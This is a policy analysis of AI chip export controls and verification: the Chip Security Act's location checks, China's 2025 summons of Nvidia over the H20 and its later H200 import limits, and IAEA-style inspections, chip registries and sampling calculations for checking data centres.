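Supporters say BIS faces a trade-off today. Restricting exports broadly loses sales for American companies and pushes buyers towards Chinese chips, while approving more exports means more chips are diverted to unauthorized users. The Center for AI Safety argues that location checks would ease this dilemma, because BIS could approve sales it would otherwise have to refuse and concentrate its officers on suspicious cases.

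Rudometkin's reaction gives this argument some support. He said his company would gladly install Nvidia's tool if it helped customers get approval. But location checks only make it easier for BIS to approve licences. Commerce would still have to grant them more readily, and until it does, a buyer in Malaysia is subject to both the licensing rule and the tracking.

The chip industry's main public objection has been feasibility. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could implement the measures. He described their reaction in technical discussions as "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom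 America, which relays the interview, adds that they never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm it.

Foster wants the bill to pass, and his account is the only evidence of what Nvidia said in those meetings. But it is believable, because less than three weeks later Nvidia announced that it would make its own location tool compulsory for many foreign customers. The association may also have been partly right. It is fairly simple to check which country a cooperative customer's chips are in, but much harder to design a check that a smuggler with the chip on a workbench can't defeat. The bill's qualification about what is practicable leaves Commerce to decide which kind of check it wants.

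Location tracking could also reduce sales, because a foreign buyer with a choice may prefer a chip that does not report its position to an American company. Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025) reports that Beijing summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over location tracking and other alleged security risks. Outside China, though, tracking would probably reduce Nvidia's sales less than tighter export controls would.

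Critics concerned with security have compared the plan to the Clipper chip, which the US government promoted in 1993. The chip encrypted telephone calls but gave the authorities a way to decrypt them. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed how users could defeat that access while still using the encryption. The comparison is poor in one important respect, because a chip that signs a random number gives nobody a means of reading its owner's data. But the chip does need firmware that responds to outside messages, and a mistake in that firmware could give an attacker a way in. The collected results would also be valuable to a spy, since they would show roughly where a country keeps its computing power.

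The Center for AI Safety replies that the data would stay with companies, which would notify the authorities only if they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering, and that no agency would receive a live feed. This describes the narrower reporting duty of 2025. Under the March version, BIS would also receive reports of chips that had merely failed to confirm their location. The Center also notes that operators already monitor each chip's power use and temperature, which can reveal far more than whether the chip is still within 50 miles of its declared site. That is a fair point, but operators choose to collect those readings and can stop.

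The location check could also lead to broader controls on chips, and supporters of the check have publicly discussed such controls. IAPS, which favours location verification, has suggested that regulators might later use other mechanisms to lock or slow down chips in restricted places. The bill provides for enhanced mechanisms after a two-year assessment. Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that he plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027, under which an advanced chip would need a licence to operate and someone would verify the licence before the chip could connect.

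### Stopping at detection

A landmark can detect within milliseconds whether a chip has answered in time, but acting on the result takes far longer. The exporter has to rule out a fault and report to BIS, whose investigation could take months. Even then, if the chip is already in China, nobody can stop it from running, and BIS can only act against the people who sent it there.

Location checks help by preventing later shipments. Suppose a smuggling ring moves 2,000 chips a month to China. If BIS discovers it after a year, 24,000 chips have arrived, and at the effective speed assumed earlier they could do 10²⁶ operations in about four months. If location checks expose the ring after three months, only 6,000 have arrived, and the same work would take 16 months. The checks would therefore do little against a single large delivery, but much more against smuggling that has to continue for years.

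This depends on whether BIS can follow up the leads. It has a small budget and outdated technology, according to IAPS, and location checks would generate many false alarms. If a million exported chips had to pass a location check once a week, and one in a thousand failed for a reason other than smuggling, exporters would have 1,000 unexplained failures every week. Most of these chips would respond again after a restart or a repair, and the March version allows time for that. But if only one in ten still failed to respond, BIS would receive more than 5,000 reports a year about chips that nobody had smuggled.

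With geofencing, all 1,000 chips would stop each week, and a few of these failures could interrupt a training run across a whole data centre. With detection alone, the chips keep running while someone makes a phone call or checks a cable. An attacker who broke into a detection-only system could learn where chips were or fake a reply, but could not shut down a hospital's servers.

The buyer's government also keeps more of its independence. A Malaysian ministry might dislike having an American company check on its chips, but neither a failed check nor a dispute with Washington would switch the chips off. Washington's leverage would be limited to future purchases, which it already controls through export licences. A site with no outside connection could not respond to a landmark, but the March version also permits audits, so Commerce could let the site accept audit visits instead.

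The drawback of stopping at detection, for the United States, is that successful smugglers keep working chips. A geofence could make a stolen chip useless until someone defeated it, which would reduce what buyers in China were willing to pay. It would help less against a determined government, because a laboratory able to extract keys and fake a location could probably defeat a geofence too. Because a geofence would also interrupt many honest owners, detection alone is the better choice for a first law, provided that BIS gets enough staff to investigate what the checks find.

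Later laws could go beyond detection, because the clause against kill switches and geofencing restricts only what this law requires. Under a licensing law of the kind Foster plans, Commerce could refuse to renew the licence of any chip that failed its location check. A chip that left the permitted area would then stop working, as it would under a geofence, but a few days or weeks later.

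## How a buyer state reacts: China and the Nvidia H20

China's government objected to American chip tracking more than a year before Congress came close to requiring it. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over the H20, an AI chip the company had designed for the Chinese market. No US law required a tracking device or an off-switch in the H20, and nobody had publicly shown that it contained either. The episode is therefore some evidence that a control can affect a buyer's trust before the control exists.

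### A tracking bill, a sales permit and a summons

The H20 is less powerful than the H100, which US rules kept out of China at the time. Qian (2025) reports in *Nvidia Says Its Chips Have No Backdoor Security Risks Amid Chinese Concerns* that the H20 launched in 2023, and that the US restricted its sale in April 2025 and lifted the restriction in July.

While the H20 was off the market, members of Congress proposed tracking chips. Senator Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May, and Representative Foster proposed his own tracking bill. Trivium China's *CAC targets Nvidia's H20 chip over "backdoor" concerns* (2025) links the summons to Foster's proposal and to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The plan, released a week before the summons, recommended exploring location checks on advanced chips.

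The summons came about two weeks after Washington let H20 sales resume, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*. The CAC was concerned that someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely. It told Nvidia to explain the risks from "vulnerabilities and backdoors" and submit supporting materials, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*. A backdoor is a hidden way into a system that bypasses its normal protections. A summons is not usually a penalty under Chinese law, and the CAC did not ban the chip.

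State media connected the summons to Washington. China Daily's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) mentioned allegations of serious security risks and the calls by US lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips. A reader could easily have taken the American proposals as evidence about the H20, but the two were separate:

| Claim | Where it stood in August 2025 |
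|---|---|
| Outsiders can track the H20 and switch it off | The CAC raised the concern but published no technical evidence |
| The H20 has no backdoor or kill switch | Nvidia said so, and outsiders could not fully check |
| Exported AI chips must be able to confirm their location | Members of Congress had proposed it, and no law required it |

Even Pan Helin, who sits on an expert committee of China's industry ministry, treated the allegation as unproven. In comments that appear in CTILS's *Experts* (2025), he discussed what would follow "if Nvidia's chips really have backdoor risks".

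### What Nvidia denied

Nvidia replied on the day of the summons that its chips had no backdoors. The following week it published a longer statement, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which said that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". Nvidia was answering Beijing with "do not" and addressing Washington with "should not". It released the text in English and Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*.

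In the statement, Nvidia argues that a built-in way to disable chips would be a permanent flaw that hackers could exploit and would "fracture trust in U.S. technology". It compares this to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. The company does not object to diagnostic and monitoring software that customers know about and agree to.

Nvidia never directly addressed whether a chip should be able to confirm its location, although the CAC had raised tracking and Cotton's bill was largely about it. Nvidia's denial of backdoors and kill switches did not rule out a disclosed location check, which is neither. Four months later, Nvidia announced optional monitoring software, and in November 2026 it made location checks compulsory for cloud providers outside the United States. Those providers still know about the software, but their consent means less if they must give it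 to keep buying chips.

Nvidia's denial, even if true, could not have settled the matter, because a press statement cannot prove that a chip has no backdoor. Nvidia would also have to obey whatever Congress required later, so a proposal in Congress can weaken a buyer's trust in a supplier's future products even if the supplier has done nothing.

The 2025 bill, however, would have applied only to future exports, so a buyer who expected it to pass had a reason to stock up on H20s first. Beijing's decision to discourage purchases makes more sense if it suspected that the H20 already contained a control, or if it wanted fewer American chips for other reasons, than if it feared a future law.

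### From the H20 to the H200

By 12 August 2025, Chinese officials had sent notices to a range of companies urging them to avoid the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). The guidance was strongest for government and national-security work, whether by state enterprises or private companies.

In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20. The Commerce Department began reviewing applications case by case in January 2026, and by May it had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. But Nvidia had still earned nothing from these sales, and the main obstacle was now the Chinese government. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's chief financial officer, said the company was "uncertain whether any imports will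 be allowed into the country".

In July Chinese officials told several AI companies that they could buy limited numbers of Nvidia H200s if they said how many they needed and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). The total might be below 200,000. Zafar's *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (2026) puts that at less than half of what the companies had requested. The first batches arrived in August. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reports that ByteDance and Tencent received about 10,000 each and that Beijing wanted them to keep the rest of their allowance outside the mainland.

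| H200 chips for Chinese companies, 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| US limit for each approved company | Up to 100,000 |
| Total that the companies requested | More than 400,000 |
| Total that Beijing was considering in July | Possibly under 200,000 |
| Received by each of several large companies | About 10,000 |
| In storage in Hong Kong in early November | About 600,000 |

The Hong Kong figure comes from two unnamed people quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). If it is right, Beijing was holding back chips equal to about 30 per cent of the AI computing power in China at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's middle estimate.

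The figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Kress, by then interim chief executive, said on 17 November that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of H200-family products to China in the quarter to 25 October. At an assumed $25,000 each, that would come to only 96,000 chips. Sales in other quarters, or chips that Nvidia had not yet booked as sold, may account for some of the difference.

Kress also said that Nvidia had stopped shipping these products to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) notes that she did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent, so it would be wrong to count it as a Chinese decision. Nvidia could easily afford the halt, since the $2.4 billion was about 2 per cent of the $115.8 billion in revenue it reported for the quarter.

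### The substitution argument

Nvidia's warning about trust is a short form of a common argument against mandatory controls:

1. Buyers value freedom from outside control enough to give something up for it.
2. They have alternatives without the control, or can build them.
3. Mandatory controls will therefore drive buyers to other chips and shrink the market that the controls govern.

China's government accepts the first premise for its own computers. It issued its firmest warnings about government and national-security work, where a leak or a foreign shutdown would do the most damage.

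Chinese companies, however, requested far more H200s than Beijing would allow, and some bought through intermediaries. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Blackwell chips, which Washington still bars, cost more than 20 million yuan. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered over 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that US rules permit, with a combined list price of more than $35 billion. Demand on this scale, a year after the summons, suggests that the CAC's suspicions did little to deter companies. But none of these chips had a known off-switch, so the purchases cannot show how companies would react to a real one.

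The evidence for the second premise depends on the type of work. Chinese chips still lack some of the H200's capabilities, which matter most for training. Beijing's policy reflects this. Officials allowed some H200s for training but asked companies to use Chinese processors for inference (running finished models). Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) thought Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while still aiming for self-sufficiency.

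James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, writes that Chinese-made chips have cornered the home market. This is weak evidence that companies chose to switch, because blocking foreign chips at the border raises the market share of domestic ones whatever buyers prefer. The tripled server prices suggest that many companies would have bought Nvidia's chips if they could.

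Even if both premises are true, the conclusion needs qualifying. Suppose a country would buy 100,000 American chips without controls, and a mandatory control drives away 40 per cent of those sales. The control then covers 60,000 chips that would otherwise be uncontrolled. But the United States loses the other influence that the remaining 40,000 sales would have given it, such as the power to refuse future chips and software. The more serious long-term worry is that the lost sales give a competing chipmaker money to improve its products and sell them to other countries.

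### Did Beijing want domestic chips anyway?

Beijing may have restricted Nvidia's chips mainly to protect its own chipmakers. The Chinese government had wanted a domestic chip industry for years, and The Straits Times attributes the slow H200 approvals to fears that an influx of American processors would hold that industry back and to concerns about cybersecurity.

Telling companies to keep their H200s outside the mainland fits protectionism better than security. It does little against a backdoor, because an American off-switch would work just as well in a data centre abroad and the companies' data would still pass through the chips. It does protect Chinese chipmakers from competition at home, which is the reason Deccan Chronicle gives. Security better explains the 2025 guidance's emphasis on government work, although a government's own purchases are also the easiest for it to steer.

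Beijing's preference for Chinese chips in inference fits both motives. It gives domestic chipmakers the work their products can already do, and it keeps everyday services running if someone disables the American chips.

The timing also suggests that fear of tracking was not the main cause. A House committee approved the Chip Security Act in March 2026, but Beijing relaxed its restrictions on the H200 four months later. The committee's clause against kill switches might have reassured Chinese officials, but the bill still required checks on diversion. The July reports attribute the change to rapidly rising demand for AI processors.

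The United States had already shown that it could cut off China's supply without putting anything in a chip. It blocked the H20 with an export rule in April 2025, as it had done with stronger chips since 2022. Even if Congress had dropped every tracking proposal that spring, Beijing would still have had good reason to reduce its dependence on Nvidia.

China probably imposed most of its 2026 import restrictions to protect domestic industry, while security concerns seem to have mattered more in its guidance on government use. The tracking proposals from American lawmakers gave the CAC a public reason to question Nvidia. This hurt Nvidia, but the record does not show that the proposals caused a large loss of sales.

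### Whose refusal limits sales

Supporters of controls answer that the substitution argument overlooks buyers whom the US government would otherwise refuse for fear of smuggling. If location checks eased that fear, they would give more buyers access to chips.

Both effects can occur together, and the balance depends on which government is blocking sales. A check that satisfies US officials can bring the buyer more chips if Washington is blocking them, but if the buyer's own government is refusing them, the check brings none and may harden the refusal.

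The substitution argument is stronger for a rival such as China. Washington had cleared far more H200s for export than Beijing would let in, so a new American safeguard would not have helped. Washington itself bars Blackwell chips, but a location check cannot make them exportable to China because China is the forbidden location. To allow these exports, US officials would want control over how the chips were used or the power to shut them down, and the CAC objected to remote shutdown in 2025.

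The wider-access reply is more convincing for states that make no advanced AI chips of their own. These states cannot easily turn to Chinese suppliers either, since those suppliers can hardly have many chips to spare while Chinese companies are paying triple for the H200. Brazil and Indonesia, for example, are among the five countries whose buyers have generally needed a US licence since November 2026. Washington requires the licence because it fears diversion, a concern that a credible location check directly addresses.

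The same rule exempts qualifying buyers with headquarters in the United States, as long as the exporter reports the sale, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Indonesia without the licence that an Indonesian competitor would need. Indonesia gets computing power more easily if an American company owns it, but this wider access does little for the country's independence. Washington could reduce the disadvantage to local companies by extending the exemption to those whose chips pass location checks.

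The rule also requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre, in any country, that provides significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold is roughly 750 H100s. Beijing had been telling companies to keep their H200s outside the mainland, and Washington has now made it harder for them to use large numbers of American chips abroad. Without a licence, a Malaysian data centre with Chinese customers may have to give up either those customers or new American chips.

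Allies fall between these cases. Most can already buy advanced chips, so they would gain little from a location check, but they would probably accept one because they have no ready replacement for Nvidia. An off-switch would be harder to accept, particularly in Europe, where the June order had already raised fears of a shutdown. European governments could not replace American chips quickly, but they could fund the development of their own chips and reserve sensitive work for those, much as Beijing steered government users away from the H20.

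## On-site inspections: nuclear safeguards as a model for data centres

A government that would never accept a foreign-controlled off-switch for its data centres may still accept foreign inspectors, as nearly every country with nuclear power stations already does. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked body, checks that states without nuclear weapons do not turn civilian uranium or plutonium into bombs. Its inspectors report what they find and governments decide how to respond, but the inspectors cannot shut down a reactor themselves. Under most detailed proposals for AI treaties, inspectors would visit data centres on the same principle.

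### How nuclear safeguards work

The IAEA calls its checks safeguards. A state that has promised not to acquire nuclear weapons signs an agreement covering the nuclear material on its territory, and the two sides then follow a routine:

1. The state declares how much nuclear material it has and where, and hands over the design of each facility. Inspectors confirm that the building matches the drawings.
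2. Operators keep accounts of the material that arrives, leaves or stays in storage. Inspectors compare these accounts with their own measurements.
3. Inspectors put numbered seals on containers they have checked, and install cameras. At the next visit, an intact seal can save them from measuring the contents again.
4. They return for routine inspections and, in some countries, for random ones at short notice.
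5. To look for secret sites, the agency studies satellite images and follows up tips from national intelligence agencies. States that have accepted an "additional protocol" must also let inspectors visit suspicious places that they never declared.

The IAEA says more than 1,300 facilities and other locations are under safeguards. Its inspectors checked about 27,900 seals in 2021. Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament website, counts 2,262 inspections between July 2021 and June 2022, which is fewer than two per location.

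Inspectors have limited access to a site. The IAEA and the state agree in writing how the checks will work at each facility, including where inspectors take their measurements. According to the IAEA's 2022 glossary, a state can also withdraw material from safeguards for a permitted military use, such as fuelling a naval reactor, if it first makes an arrangement with the agency. An AI agreement that copied this exemption would leave military data centres unchecked, even though their chips could train the same models as those in civilian data centres.

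*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found no state that had tried to divert a bomb's worth of material from a site under comprehensive safeguards. But Iraq came close to building a bomb at secret sites while inspectors were visiting its declared ones. The IAEA has investigated hidden facilities in four countries, and in three of them (Syria, North Korea and Iran) it learned of the sites mainly from intelligence agencies.

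### How the IAEA decides when to return

The IAEA wants to discover a theft before the thief has a weapon. It therefore starts from the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn a given material into the metal parts of a bomb. The IAEA's 2001 glossary sets out the resulting goals for detecting a sudden theft:

| Material | Amount that could make one bomb | Conversion time | Detection goal |
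|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | 1 month |
| The same materials inside used reactor fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The goals follow the conversion times only loosely. A state could turn stolen plutonium metal into bomb parts in ten days, but the agency aims to detect the theft within a month. This is partly because conversion time excludes the time needed to move the material and assemble the weapon. The agency presumably also had to consider what more frequent visits would cost.

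The IAEA can accept longer intervals between inspections in a country where it has found no sign of hidden nuclear activity. Its newer plans also set the frequency of inspections for each country individually, so a country that opens more of its territory to inspectors can receive fewer visits.

### Where the logic breaks down for chips

For computing power, the equivalent of conversion time is the time a site needs to finish a forbidden training run. At the speed assumed earlier, 32,000 H100s would take about 90 days to do 10²⁶ operations, so quarterly visits to a site of that size would match the nuclear rule. A site with 100,000 chips would need monthly visits, and one with a million would need a visit every two or three days, so inspectors could reasonably be stationed there permanently.

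A more basic problem is that inspectors could not detect a forbidden training run by counting chips. Stolen plutonium leaves a gap in the accounts, but chips used for forbidden training stay in their racks. An operator can switch a cluster from weather forecasting to forbidden training in minutes, and switch it back before the inspectors arrive. A nuclear plant can also make undeclared material, but this may leave particles that inspectors can find. A training run leaves logs, which the operator may be able to edit.

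Late detection is also harder to remedy in data centres than at nuclear sites. If inspectors discover that plutonium is missing before anyone has made a bomb, other governments can still demand its return. A training run produces a file, and there may be copies in several countries by the time an inspector learns of it.

Finally, conversion times for nuclear material depend on chemistry and metalworking, and the IAEA gave the same figures in 2022 as in 2001. The equivalent time for chips keeps shrinking as hardware improves, and may shrink further as developers learn to reach a given capability with less computing. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expect these efficiency gains to make every agreement harder to enforce.

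Periodic visits are best for checking things that change slowly, such as how many chips a site has and whether anyone has tampered with them. To find out what the chips are doing, people or devices have to monitor them between visits.

### What inspectors would do in a data centre

In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) propose that inspectors compare the identity numbers of a data centre's chips with the declared inventory, calculate the site's total computing power, look for tampering and read the records of large training runs. They think detecting an unauthorised run would probably require chips that keep activity logs. Even then, an operator might doctor the logs or hide unauthorised hardware.

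Baker worked out procedures for the inventory check. States would have to keep their most advanced AI chips in declared places and report each chip's identifying number. Inspectors would pick numbers at random and ask the operator to produce those chips. They would also count the chips in the server rooms, search other rooms, and watch the exits in case someone tried to remove racks before they could be inspected. A minimum storage time after each delivery would stop operators from claiming that a missing chip had just left for another site.

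Baker also roughly estimated that inspecting the relevant data centres would cost about as much as nuclear inspections or less, though the estimate could be off by a factor of up to ten. The IAEA carried out about 2,900 field inspections in each of 2019 and 2020, and the world then had between 100 and 1,000 large data centres, many of them without advanced AI chips.

Newer proposals go further and would require continuous monitoring. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) requires continuous on-site verification at declared clusters, probably through resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and on-chip mechanisms. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that the parties jointly monitor the doors through which chips enter and leave. It rates this as feasible within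 two years, because data centres already have fences and cameras. The inspectors' own cameras would point at the chips to show whether anyone removed, added or modified them.

A lighter approach is to monitor data centres remotely and send inspectors only to check the monitoring equipment. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would limit inspections to the largest clusters, where inspectors might examine randomly chosen racks for signs of tampering with the remote monitoring. The IAEA uses its seals in the same way. Ansari similarly argues that hardware for a treaty needs to reveal tampering, as a seal does, but need not withstand every attack. This standard is much easier for engineers to meet, but it works only if someone inspects the hardware in person.

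None of this finds an undeclared data centre. Of the eight proposals for AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include on-site inspectors and six include challenge inspections, which one party can demand at short notice when it suspects another of a violation. They conclude that as violations require less computing power, finding hidden sites is the first task to become impossible. Satellites reliably spot data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones.

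*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) estimates how many inspections it would take to catch a violator who split a training run among many small hidden sites. For a run of 10²⁶ operations, inspectors would need 329 visits a year to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one site within two years, if each site held 2,048 chips. With 16 chips per site, they would need 2,649 visits a year, slightly more than the IAEA's total for 2021–22. If they also failed to recognise half of the hidden sites they visited, the number would double to 5,297. For a run of 10²⁵ operations on 16-chip sites, they would need about 24,000 visits a year even if they recognised every hidden site they visited. All these figures assume that inspectors know how large the hidden sites are, which they might not in practice.

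People who work at a site may notice what inspectors miss. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to verify an agreement, three of which rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. These need little new technology, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

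### Chip registries

An inspector needs a list of the chips that should be in a data centre to notice that one is missing. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include a registry of chip locations. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes that an international body register chip factories and data centres as well as chips.

The United States does not have such a list for the chips it exports. BIS knows what exporters have shipped, but IAPS points out that these cumulative records do not show what a site holds today. Exporters' record-keeping duties do not cover inventory logs either. Only pre-approved foreign data centres must keep these logs, and they must also report twice a year. Extending these requirements to other large buyers would be a modest change and would make every later inspection more useful.

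A new registry would also have to account for the chips already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, of which researchers have traced 15.7 million to a particular company. Hundreds of thousands of the rest, and possibly millions, have no known owner. A registry that relied on owners to report their chips would miss those whose owners wanted to conceal them.

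For a state, registration means telling others where its computing power is. Baker considers this acceptable because the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. But they did so under treaties that bound both sides. A BIS registry for American exports would give the United States information about Malaysia's data centres without giving Malaysia any about America's.

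### US checks abroad

The United States already sends officials to carry out end-use checks on exported goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does some checks before it grants a licence and others after the goods arrive (Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, 2026). BIS completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, all but 54 of them after shipment, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Export control officers at US embassies and consulates did about 88 per cent of the checks.

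That is close to the number of inspections the IAEA makes, but BIS has to cover every kind of controlled export, from aircraft parts to laboratory equipment. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) found that in fiscal 2024 officers checked 174 shipments to China and Hong Kong out of nearly 1.8 million, or about one in 10,000. BIS staff had left 99 checks from the previous five years open, including 23 that officers had never carried out. Managers learned of the backlog from the auditors. According to GAO, the audit office of Congress, BIS had 585 funded positions in 2024 for all its work and no long-term plan for how many people it needs.

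American officers have no right to enter a foreign company's premises, so they need the company's cooperation and often its government's. If they cannot get in, they rate the shipment "unverified". BIS can then put the buyer on its Unverified List, which makes further purchases harder. Export Compliance Daily reports that BIS added 18 companies and other buyers to this list in one batch, and that it has moved some buyers that evaded checks to the stricter Entity List.

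Since October 2022 BIS has also applied these penalties when a foreign government blocks a check for too long. The number of checks in China and Hong Kong rose from 62 to 238 in the following fiscal year, probably partly because China ended its pandemic restrictions. The increase still suggests that a government may allow checks when its companies would otherwise lose supplies, but this pressure works only on buyers who still want American goods.

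Inspectors can be deceived even when they are given access. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three men, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. According to IAPS's account of the indictment, they allegedly showed inspectors dummy servers with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers in place of machines already in China. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the visit. IAPS recommends that inspectors test whether the equipment works. A stronger check is to have a running chip sign a challenge with its secret key, which identifies the chip more reliably than a serial-number sticker.

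### How many chips to check

Inspectors rarely need to examine every chip. Suppose a site declares 100,000 chips and 1 per cent of them are missing. Each chip that an inspector picks at random has a 99 per cent chance of being in place, so the chance that 300 picks all turn out to be in place is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

The inspector therefore has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one gap. The size of the site hardly matters, so 300 checks would work just as well at a site with 20,000 chips. The IAEA aims for a 90 per cent chance of detection when it wants a high one and 20 per cent when a low one is enough. Here those targets would take about 230 and 23 checks.

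| Chips missing from a site of 100,000 | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding a gap | Chance of finding a gap with 300 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (10%) | 29 | Almost 100% |
| 1,000 (1%) | About 300 | 95% |
| 100 (0.1%) | About 3,000 | 26% |
| 10 (0.01%) | About 26,000 | 3% |

Random checks are weak against small violations. In the general case that *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) analyses, auditors who check a tenth of all items will almost certainly catch at least one bad item if there are 50, but have only a 10 per cent chance if there is only one. This weakness matters less for chips, because 100 missing H100s would need about 80 years to do 10²⁶ operations. A state could collect 100,000 chips by taking 100 from each of 1,000 large sites, but inspectors who made 300 checks at just ten of those sites would have a 95 per cent chance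 of finding a chip missing.

The calculation assumes that inspectors choose the chips themselves and that each check distinguishes real chips from dummies. It covers only chips on the list, so an operator could pass the test while keeping thousands of undeclared chips in the next room.

BIS staff check shipments that look risky rather than a random sample. This finds more violations per visit, but the results are weak evidence about all the other shipments. The same caution applies to results from Blue Lantern, the State Department's similar programme for weapons exports. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense export checks find compliance improvements* reports that fewer than a third of the Blue Lantern cases closed in fiscal 2025 were unfavourable. A regulator with enough staff would use targeted visits to catch smugglers and random ones to estimate how much it was missing.

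### Fixed dates or surprise visits

The March version of the Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department accept "periodic on-site audits or inventories". Rehman worries that operators who know the date of an inspection can move incriminating equipment out beforehand.

The difference is easy to calculate. Suppose one inspector visits every 91 days, while another makes surprise visits that average four a year and are equally likely on any day, whatever happened the day before. The chance that the second inspector arrives during a violation is

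1 − e^(−4 × days ÷ 365)

A violator facing the first inspector can start the day after a visit.

| Length of violation | Chance of a visit with fixed quarterly dates | Chance of a visit with surprise dates |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 0% | 3% |
| 29 days | 0% | 27% |
| 60 days | 0% | 48% |
| 90 days | 0% | 63% |
| 180 days | 100% | 86% |

With fixed visits, the operator of 100,000 chips could complete a 29-day run of 10²⁶ operations every quarter without meeting an inspector. If the visits were a surprise, each run would carry a 27 per cent risk of an inspection while it was under way, and the risk over four runs would be 72 per cent. That could deter a company whose executives might go to prison, but it would do less to deter a government that wanted only one run. A million-chip site could finish the same run in three days, with almost no risk under either schedule.

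Fixed visits are better than random ones against long violations, because random dates can leave a gap of six months or more. This matters for the Chip Security Act, which is about smuggling. Rehman's example of equipment leaving before an inspection fits a site that is hiding something it should not have, whereas a smuggler has to hide the absence of chips that the inspector expects to see. If the chips have moved to Shenzhen permanently, an inspector could find them missing even after announcing the visit a year ahead.

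Rehman is still right that predictable audits help smugglers, who can use the warning to set up dummy chips or borrow real ones from another site. The IAEA lists both tricks among ways a state might hide a theft of nuclear material. Requiring each chip to sign a challenge would expose the dummies, and visiting several sites simultaneously would make borrowing harder. With both precautions, scheduled audits would work reasonably well against smuggling but poorly against forbidden training.

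Four surprise visits a year disrupt an operator more than four scheduled ones. Baker assumed that examining one chip would put 100 chips out of use for a day. On that assumption, a 100,000-chip site would lose about a third of 1 per cent of its annual output to four visits with 300 checks each. A surprise visit could add to that loss by interrupting a training run and holding up every chip in it, whereas a scheduled visit could fall between runs. Inspectors could avoid most of this disruption by reading serial numbers and challenging chips while they run, and by opening machines only when something looked wrong.

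A mixture of scheduled and surprise visits works better than either alone, and Rehman also wants both. Each year, one full count on a fixed date and an average of three surprise visits would lower the chance of catching a 29-day run only from 27 per cent, with surprise visits alone, to 21 per cent. It would also guarantee that nobody could hide a missing chip for more than a year without faking the chip. Commerce could require this without a change in the bill, since "periodic" does not rule out short notice.

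Surprise inspections are harder to carry out abroad. Where American officers must arrange a visit through the host government, the request warns the operator. IAPS suggests that private auditors accredited by BIS could carry out some of the inspections. An exporter could then include a clause in the sales contract allowing an auditor to visit at a day's notice, and a buyer who turned the auditor away would risk losing future deliveries.

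### What inspectors see, and what they cannot do

Inspections leave a state in control of its chips but require it to let foreigners into its buildings. Unlike the reader of an attestation report, an inspector in the data hall may see how the operator has connected and cooled the machines, who works there, and perhaps which customers' names are on the cages.

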